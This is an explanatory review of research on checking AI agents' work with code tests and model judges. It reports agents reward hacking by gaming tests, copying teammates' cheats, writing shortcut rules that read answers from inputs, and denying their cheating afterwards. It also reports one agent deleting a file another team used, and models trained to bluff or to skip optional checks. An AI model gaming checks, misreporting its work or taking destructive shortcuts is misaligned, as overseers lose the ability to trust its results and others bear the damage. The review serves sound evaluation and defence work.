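Agents sometimes pass a check in a way that its author never intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*. It is hard to count because cheating and honest work can both produce a pass. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark from 2025, alters unit tests so that they contradict the written task. No honest solution can pass these tests, so every pass counts as cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, instead plants a shortcut in each task and uses a program to detect whether the agent took it. The tasks can therefore remain solvable, which makes them closer to ordinary work.

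Current models cheat at very different rates. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. In the tracker's results, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists other results from the tracker, including 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 14.1% for Claude Opus 5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

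The uncertainty ranges are wide, such as 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so small differences in rank mean little. Gray Swan also counts improper shortcuts other than gaming checks. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. The rates therefore show which models tend to take improper shortcuts, but not how often a model will game a particular gate.

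The UK government's AI Security Institute also describes cheating in all of its capability evaluations, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from the institute's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Most of the models didn't admit to cheating when asked afterwards, so a harness can't rely on the agent to disclose it.

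When an agent can see the tests a code gate uses, the prospect of automatic acceptance may be enough to prompt cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work.

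Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. The agents shared a record of submissions, and 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated. Most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated, but that figure is hard to interpret because about the same share cheated in the first experiment without seeing an example. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

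A harness can make cheating harder by running its own copy of the tests, which the agent can't edit, and by keeping some of them hidden. Vaid's results suggest that it should also remove rejected cheats from any record that other agents read. This is awkward for code-gated reflection, which normally returns a rejected attempt to the agent that made it. Vaid tested exposure to teammates' cheats, and seeing its own may affect an agent differently. Still, restarting from the last honest version may be safer than asking the agent to revise the cheat.

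### Work that code can't score

A program can check that the quotations in an essay are genuine and that the numbers in a research report match the log, but not whether the essay is clear or the research question was worth asking. A model can write an answer key (a list of acceptable answers) for a program to compare the work with, so that code still decides whether the work passes.

The *Judging Is Not Enumerating* experiments suggest that such a key will leave out many good answers. Chen and colleagues showed models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and scored the results with F1, which combines the share of picked words that were right with the share of right words that were picked. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.77 when it judged one word at a time but only 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fitted. When smaller Qwen models wrote the rule as a short program,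 the program scored about 0.98 or higher. It is therefore better to ask a model for a rule than for a list. But nobody has a short rule for good prose, so that kind of work still needs a human reviewer or a model judge.

In November, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *JAMS*, combined a judge with code checks. Their system searches for better ways to use a language model for decisions with fixed options, such as which tool should handle a request. A coding agent writes programs that query the model and combine its answers, and the search keeps the best ones. The goal is a program that also works on tasks not used in the search.

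In a pilot without a gate, the agent took a shortcut on one task, controlling household devices, by writing about 250 lines of rules that read the answer directly from the input. The program got 96.9% of the held-out cases right, while the standard method that the search had started from solved none. In one of the two searches, the program never called the language model. Ordinary validation favoured the shortcut because the held-out cases came from the same task. None of the task-specific rules applied to any of the 231 questions in a separate benchmark. The program might have been excellent for someone who only needed to control those devices, but it failed because the researchers wanted generality and the score didn't measure it.

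In the full system, every program has to pass two checks before it receives a score:

1. Code runs the program on invented tasks with a simulated language model. It renames input fields, rewords instructions and shuffles the options, then checks that the program consults the model and that its decisions don't depend on the order of the options.
2. A judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, reads the program and the test records and looks for violations of ten rules, such as branching on the content of a task or storing memorised answers.

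The tests may miss a rule that only real inputs trigger, and the judge may miss a subtle numerical effect, so each can catch faults that the other misses. The judge comes from a different model family than the coding agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It sees neither the scores nor the agent's reasoning, which protects it from the confident language that has misled judges that read agents' transcripts.

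Before the main search, Hu and colleagues tried this gate on 26 shortcut programs from the pilot and three acceptable ones, and it classified all 29 correctly. Three acceptable programs are too few to estimate how often the gate rejects good programs. A gate that wrongly rejected half of them would still pass all three one time in eight. The 26 shortcuts came from only two searches and mostly broke the same rules, so they aren't 26 independent tests.

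The final program averaged 60.0% on six new tasks across five models, compared with 55.6% for the best existing method, which suggests that it works beyond the tasks used in the search. But the judge's contribution is unknown, because the pilot also differed from the main search in its starting point, tasks and length, and Hu and colleagues didn't run the main search without the judge. They acknowledge that some shortcuts may still get through.

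Using a model as the judge brings back the model judgement that gates were supposed to replace. The judge can be wrong, its verdict can change with the wording of a prompt, and it can fail silently, as the Uniphore gate did. The agent can also learn to satisfy the judge without improving its work. In the main JAMS search, 68 of 168 attempts failed a check, yet all 100 rounds ended with an accepted program. Most of those repairs may have fixed real problems, but some may only have helped the program get past the reviewer.

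The objection is weaker when work must pass both checks, because the judge can then block work but can't override a failed test. Suppose a code gate passes 20% of wrong work and rejects 5% of right work, while the judge passes 10% and rejects 21%, the rates Wang and Qi measured. If their errors are independent, the two together pass only 2% of wrong work but reject 25% of right work. Rejecting that much right work is worthwhile when a change is hard to undo, but not when a person will read the draft anyway.

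For prose and research, there may be no code gate strong enough to limit the damage from a bad judge. The judge's task is also harder than in JAMS, where it looked for ten specific faults in a program. Wang and Qi's measure still applies, since the reference can be a fixed set of examples that people label once and the developer reuses to test the judge whenever the model or the prompt changes. But experts often disagree about what counts as good writing or a promising idea, and where they do, even a high score shows only that the judge agrees with the people who labelled the examples.

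## What happens when gated reflection is used in training?

A gated loop corrects one piece of work but leaves the model unchanged, so the model may make the same mistake on the next task. Developers can also run the loop during training. When an attempt fails a check, the model reflects and tries again, and a retry that passes becomes a training example. Developers hope the model will later get such tasks right, or correct itself, without the loop.

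Most of these methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

### Keeping the correction, dropping the reflection

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, turn the loop into a training method as follows:

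1. The model attempts a task, and the environment returns a reward and some feedback.
2. If the reward is below the maximum of 1, the model writes a reflection on the attempt.
3. The model tries again with the reflection in its prompt.
4. The second attempt's reward also counts as the reflection's reward, so training favours reflections that help.
5. If the second attempt earns a reward, the model also learns to produce it from the original task alone, without the reflection.

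Step 2 is a trigger gate. In early experiments the model reflected after every attempt, including successful ones, and training became unstable. The model also sometimes found shortcuts that worked only for the current example, since a reflection on a success could just list the winning moves. Shi and colleagues don't give results for the ungated version, so the size of these effects is unknown.

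They tested the method on Frozen Lake (crossing a grid without falling into a hole), Sokoban (pushing a box onto a target) and HotpotQA with a search tool. The model didn't receive the rules of the two games. These are the average rewards after training, when the model makes one attempt without reflecting:

| Model and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With gated reflection | With a second attempt but no written reflection |
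|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Frozen Lake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Frozen Lake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The gain in Sokoban is probably so large because ordinary training achieved so little there. A model is rewarded only when it solves a puzzle, so one that almost never does has almost nothing to learn from. Much of the gain remained when the model was shown its first attempt and a general instruction to improve, instead of writing a reflection. In Frozen Lake, however, Qwen3-4B did worse with this change than with ordinary training.

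Training may not require a successful retry. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) proposes training on a model's retrospections whether or not a revision succeeds, and uses Shi and colleagues' method as a baseline.

### Practice with faulty tools

In *Agent-Reflex* (October 2026), Dong, Yang and colleagues apply a similar idea to agents whose tools fail. They built 557 simulated services with databases, tools and programs that verify the result of each task, and made some tool calls return errors modelled on real ones. Nine models attempted the tasks. An analyser model compared the successful and failed runs, found the first mistake in each failed run, and wrote rules for recovering from such mistakes.

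The harness produced training examples by restoring the service to its state just before a mistake and letting Qwen3-8B continue with the matching rule in its prompt. Dong and colleagues kept the continuation only if the verifier confirmed that it completed the task, and they deleted the rule from the stored example. In other examples, the whole task restarted or a simulated user pointed out the mistake. They then ran a round of reinforcement learning with both working and faulty tools.

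| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average on five tool-use benchmarks | Average with faulty tools or confusing users |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.2 | 12.3 |
| Untrained, with Reflexion at run time | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| EnvScaler (trained in simulated services) | 50.9 | 18.2 |
| NoisyAgent (trained with faults, no reflection examples) | 43.4 | 25.9 |
| Agent-Reflex | 58.6 | 29.1 |

The gain over the untrained model is large, but other kinds of training produce much of the same gain. Agent-World, another method that trains in simulated services, reached 53.6 on the ordinary benchmarks. Training with gated reflection therefore leads the best alternative by about 5 points there and 3 points with faults. Dong and colleagues removed each type of example in turn, and scores fell every time, most when they removed the repairs that began just before a mistake. They did not try training on unverified recoveries,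 so the contribution of the code check is unknown. A model's judgement also shaped the data, because the analyser helped decide which of the original runs had failed.

### Credit for a useful failure

*MURPHY* (November 2025), a method for code generation, also rewards failed attempts that lead to a good revision. For each problem, the model writes eight programs and the harness tests them. Only the programs that fail go back to the model, along with their test results, and the model writes eight revisions of each. Each program's reward can be the share of tests it passes.

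The method then passes credit back from the revisions to the first attempts. Under the *max rule*, a failed program's credit is its own reward or the best reward among its revisions, whichever is higher. Under the *mean rule*, it is the average of the program's own reward and the mean reward of its revisions (in the version without discounting). A made-up example with two revisions per program shows the difference:

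| First attempt | Its own reward | Rewards of its revisions | Credit, max rule | Credit, mean rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 0.2 | 1.0 and 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Program B | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.525 |

The max rule favours program A, which failed more tests but led to a complete solution, while the mean rule favours program B. In the experiments with three attempts, the max rule beat the mean rule by about 1 point with Qwen3-1.7B and by 5 to 10 points with OLMo-2-7B. One drawback of the max rule is that it gives a wrong program with one successful revision as much credit as a program that was right the first time.

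The experiments compare MURPHY with untrained models and with other methods that train on several attempts, so they don't measure its gain over single-attempt training. The closest comparison is with GRPO-MT, which gives every attempt in a chain the reward of the last one. When allowed up to three attempts, models trained with MURPHY scored 1.9 to 10.4 points higher on HumanEval and MBPP than those trained with GRPO-MT.

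### Does the trained model still need the loop?

The MURPHY experiments also compared a trained model's performance with and without a gated loop. The loop followed Reflexion. Visible tests guided the revisions, and hidden tests determined the score.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained, one attempt | Untrained, up to three attempts | Trained, one attempt | Trained, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
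| OLMo-2-7B, HumanEval | 37.2% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 74.2% | 80.1% | 79.7% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, HumanEval | 90.0% | 93.5% | 92.5% | 95.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, MBPP | 19.9% | 29.6% | 29.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 43.5% | 53.9% | 44.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MBPP | 52.1% | 70.9% | 53.3% | 73.3% |

In every row, the untrained model with the loop scored higher than the trained model without it. The difference was sometimes slight, but it was large for the Qwen models on MBPP. The trained models gained about as much from the loop as the untrained ones, and sometimes more. This is expected, because MURPHY trains models to use test feedback. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, since the loop adds extra attempts and error messages as well as a stopping rule.

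This question remains open for the other two methods. Shi and colleagues tested their trained models without the loop, although second attempts consistently scored higher than first attempts during training. Dong and colleagues compared their trained agent with an untrained one that used Reflexion, but did not test the trained agent with Reflexion.

### When training discourages checking

A model may also learn to avoid a check that rejects too much good work. Yu, Xia and colleagues studied this in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), using tiny models with 1 to 16 million parameters trained from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku. The model labels each step of a solution right or wrong as it goes, and discards and retries any step it labels wrong.

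Let *b* and *f* again be the rates of false rejection and false acceptance, here for single steps. Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning with unlimited attempts, this kind of reflection raises accuracy exactly when

*b* + *f* < 1

The check only has to reject wrong steps more often than right ones. The retry equations imply the same condition.

In one experiment, the model could choose whether to check each step, and a program judged the checked steps with fixed error rates. The program accepted 10% of wrong steps throughout. Reinforcement learning raised the share of steps the model checked to 59.8% when the program rejected 10% of correct steps, but lowered it to 0.0% when the program rejected 40% of them.

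Both settings satisfy the condition, since the error rates add up to 0.2 and 0.5. But the theorem allows unlimited attempts, while training limits the length of a solution. If 80% of the model's proposed steps are right, each accepted step takes an average of 1.35 attempts with the better check and 2 with the worse one. With the worse check, more solutions reach the length limit before they get to an answer and earn no reward, so the model does better without checking. Yu and colleagues ran this experiment only with a 4-million-parameter model on multiplication, so the exact percentages may not carry over to language models. But error rates this high do occur in practice, since the model-written tests in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* rejected at least 58% of correct solutions.

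Training can also weaken a model's own judgement while its answers improve. In one multiplication test, reinforcement learning raised the 4-million-parameter model's accuracy from 62.2% to 77.0%. Its false rejection rate fell from 23.6% to 1.8%, but its false acceptance rate rose from 2.4% to 55.5%. The reward depended only on the final answer, and approving more steps was an easy way to finish more problems. Training the model can't change a code gate's error rates like this, but the model can stop calling an optional gate, which is a reason for the harness to enforce the check.

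### Learning to satisfy the check

Since training rewards whatever passes the check, it could teach a model to exploit gaps in the check. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this by training the same model on the same 250 MBPP tasks with either MBPP's original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 105 per task). The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with five runs of 400 steps for each set.

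The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests, 47.6% were wrong, while the rest appeared to fail because of quirks in the stronger tests. The share of false passes did not grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. On new tasks, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.2 points higher than the one trained with the weak tests, which could be chance. Training with the weak tests therefore rewarded mistakes the model already made, but did not teach it to look for gaps in the tests.

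That is reassuring only for small models and short training. Zhang points out that a gap in a test suite rewards the same wrong program every time, unlike random scoring errors, which tend to average out. Zhang also cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which learning to cheat in training led to broader misbehaviour.

Models can also learn to exploit a model judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained to answer medical and science questions, with a judge awarding credit for each criterion an answer meets. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, performance peaked at step 200 and then declined. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed more often with a panel of stronger judges, performance kept improving until the end of training. Even then, the panel found that the trained model's answers did not meet some of the criteria for which it had newly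 gained credit.

One argument for code checks is that confident wording doesn't affect a test runner's result. The results above fit this argument, but they come from different models and tasks and don't directly compare code checks with judges. Current agents also cheat on code checks.

Some developers use both tests and a judge. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the harness tested each patch in a separate environment so that the model couldn't tamper with the tests. The developers also removed later versions of the code that could reveal the solution. A judge then reviewed the patches that passed, and if the model had cheated, the patch earned no reward.

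Developers can also look for gaps in their tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs (correlation 0.80). *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also proposes auditing a verifier before training against it.

### Training a model to bluff

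The same concern applies to reports. Tang and colleagues suggested that training may reward working code more than accurate reports. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a related idea by rewarding claims that a program could not check.

In one task, a model must label a Python function "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also supply an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. The answer "correct" earns a fixed reward without a check, so the model always gets that reward for calling a buggy function correct.

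Let *p* be the chance that the model's counterexample works, *r* the reward for one that does, and *b* here the reward for an unchecked "correct". As a first approximation, honesty pays when

*pr*/*b* > 1

For example, if *p* is 0.7 and "correct" earns 1 point, a working counterexample must earn more than 1.43 points. The full condition is stricter early in training, because correct functions also reinforce the answer "correct".

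Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on code, logic problems and school maths, with models of up to about 4 billion parameters. In the maths task, the unchecked answer was "I don't know". In every run above the threshold, honesty ended at more than 20%. Below the threshold, models usually learned to bluff unless their checkable answers improved quickly enough during training. In one of the logic tasks, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the internal activity of a model that had learned to bluff, so the model had not simply lost the ability to tell what the right answer was.

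In the logic tasks, a program could check proofs of both possible answers. When only valid proofs earned a reward, the models stayed 90 to 99.5% honest. This isn't possible for most code, because tests can prove a function wrong but not right. Raising the reward for counterexamples works, but only if the reward isn't set too high. At three times the threshold, both code models called about half of the correct functions buggy.

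If training rewards an agent for saying it has finished, without checking whether it has, that claim resembles the unchecked verdict of "correct". But these models gave short verdicts on single problems, not reports on long tasks. Bottman and Oblomkov did not train agents with a report gate, so their results don't show whether one would make such reports more honest.
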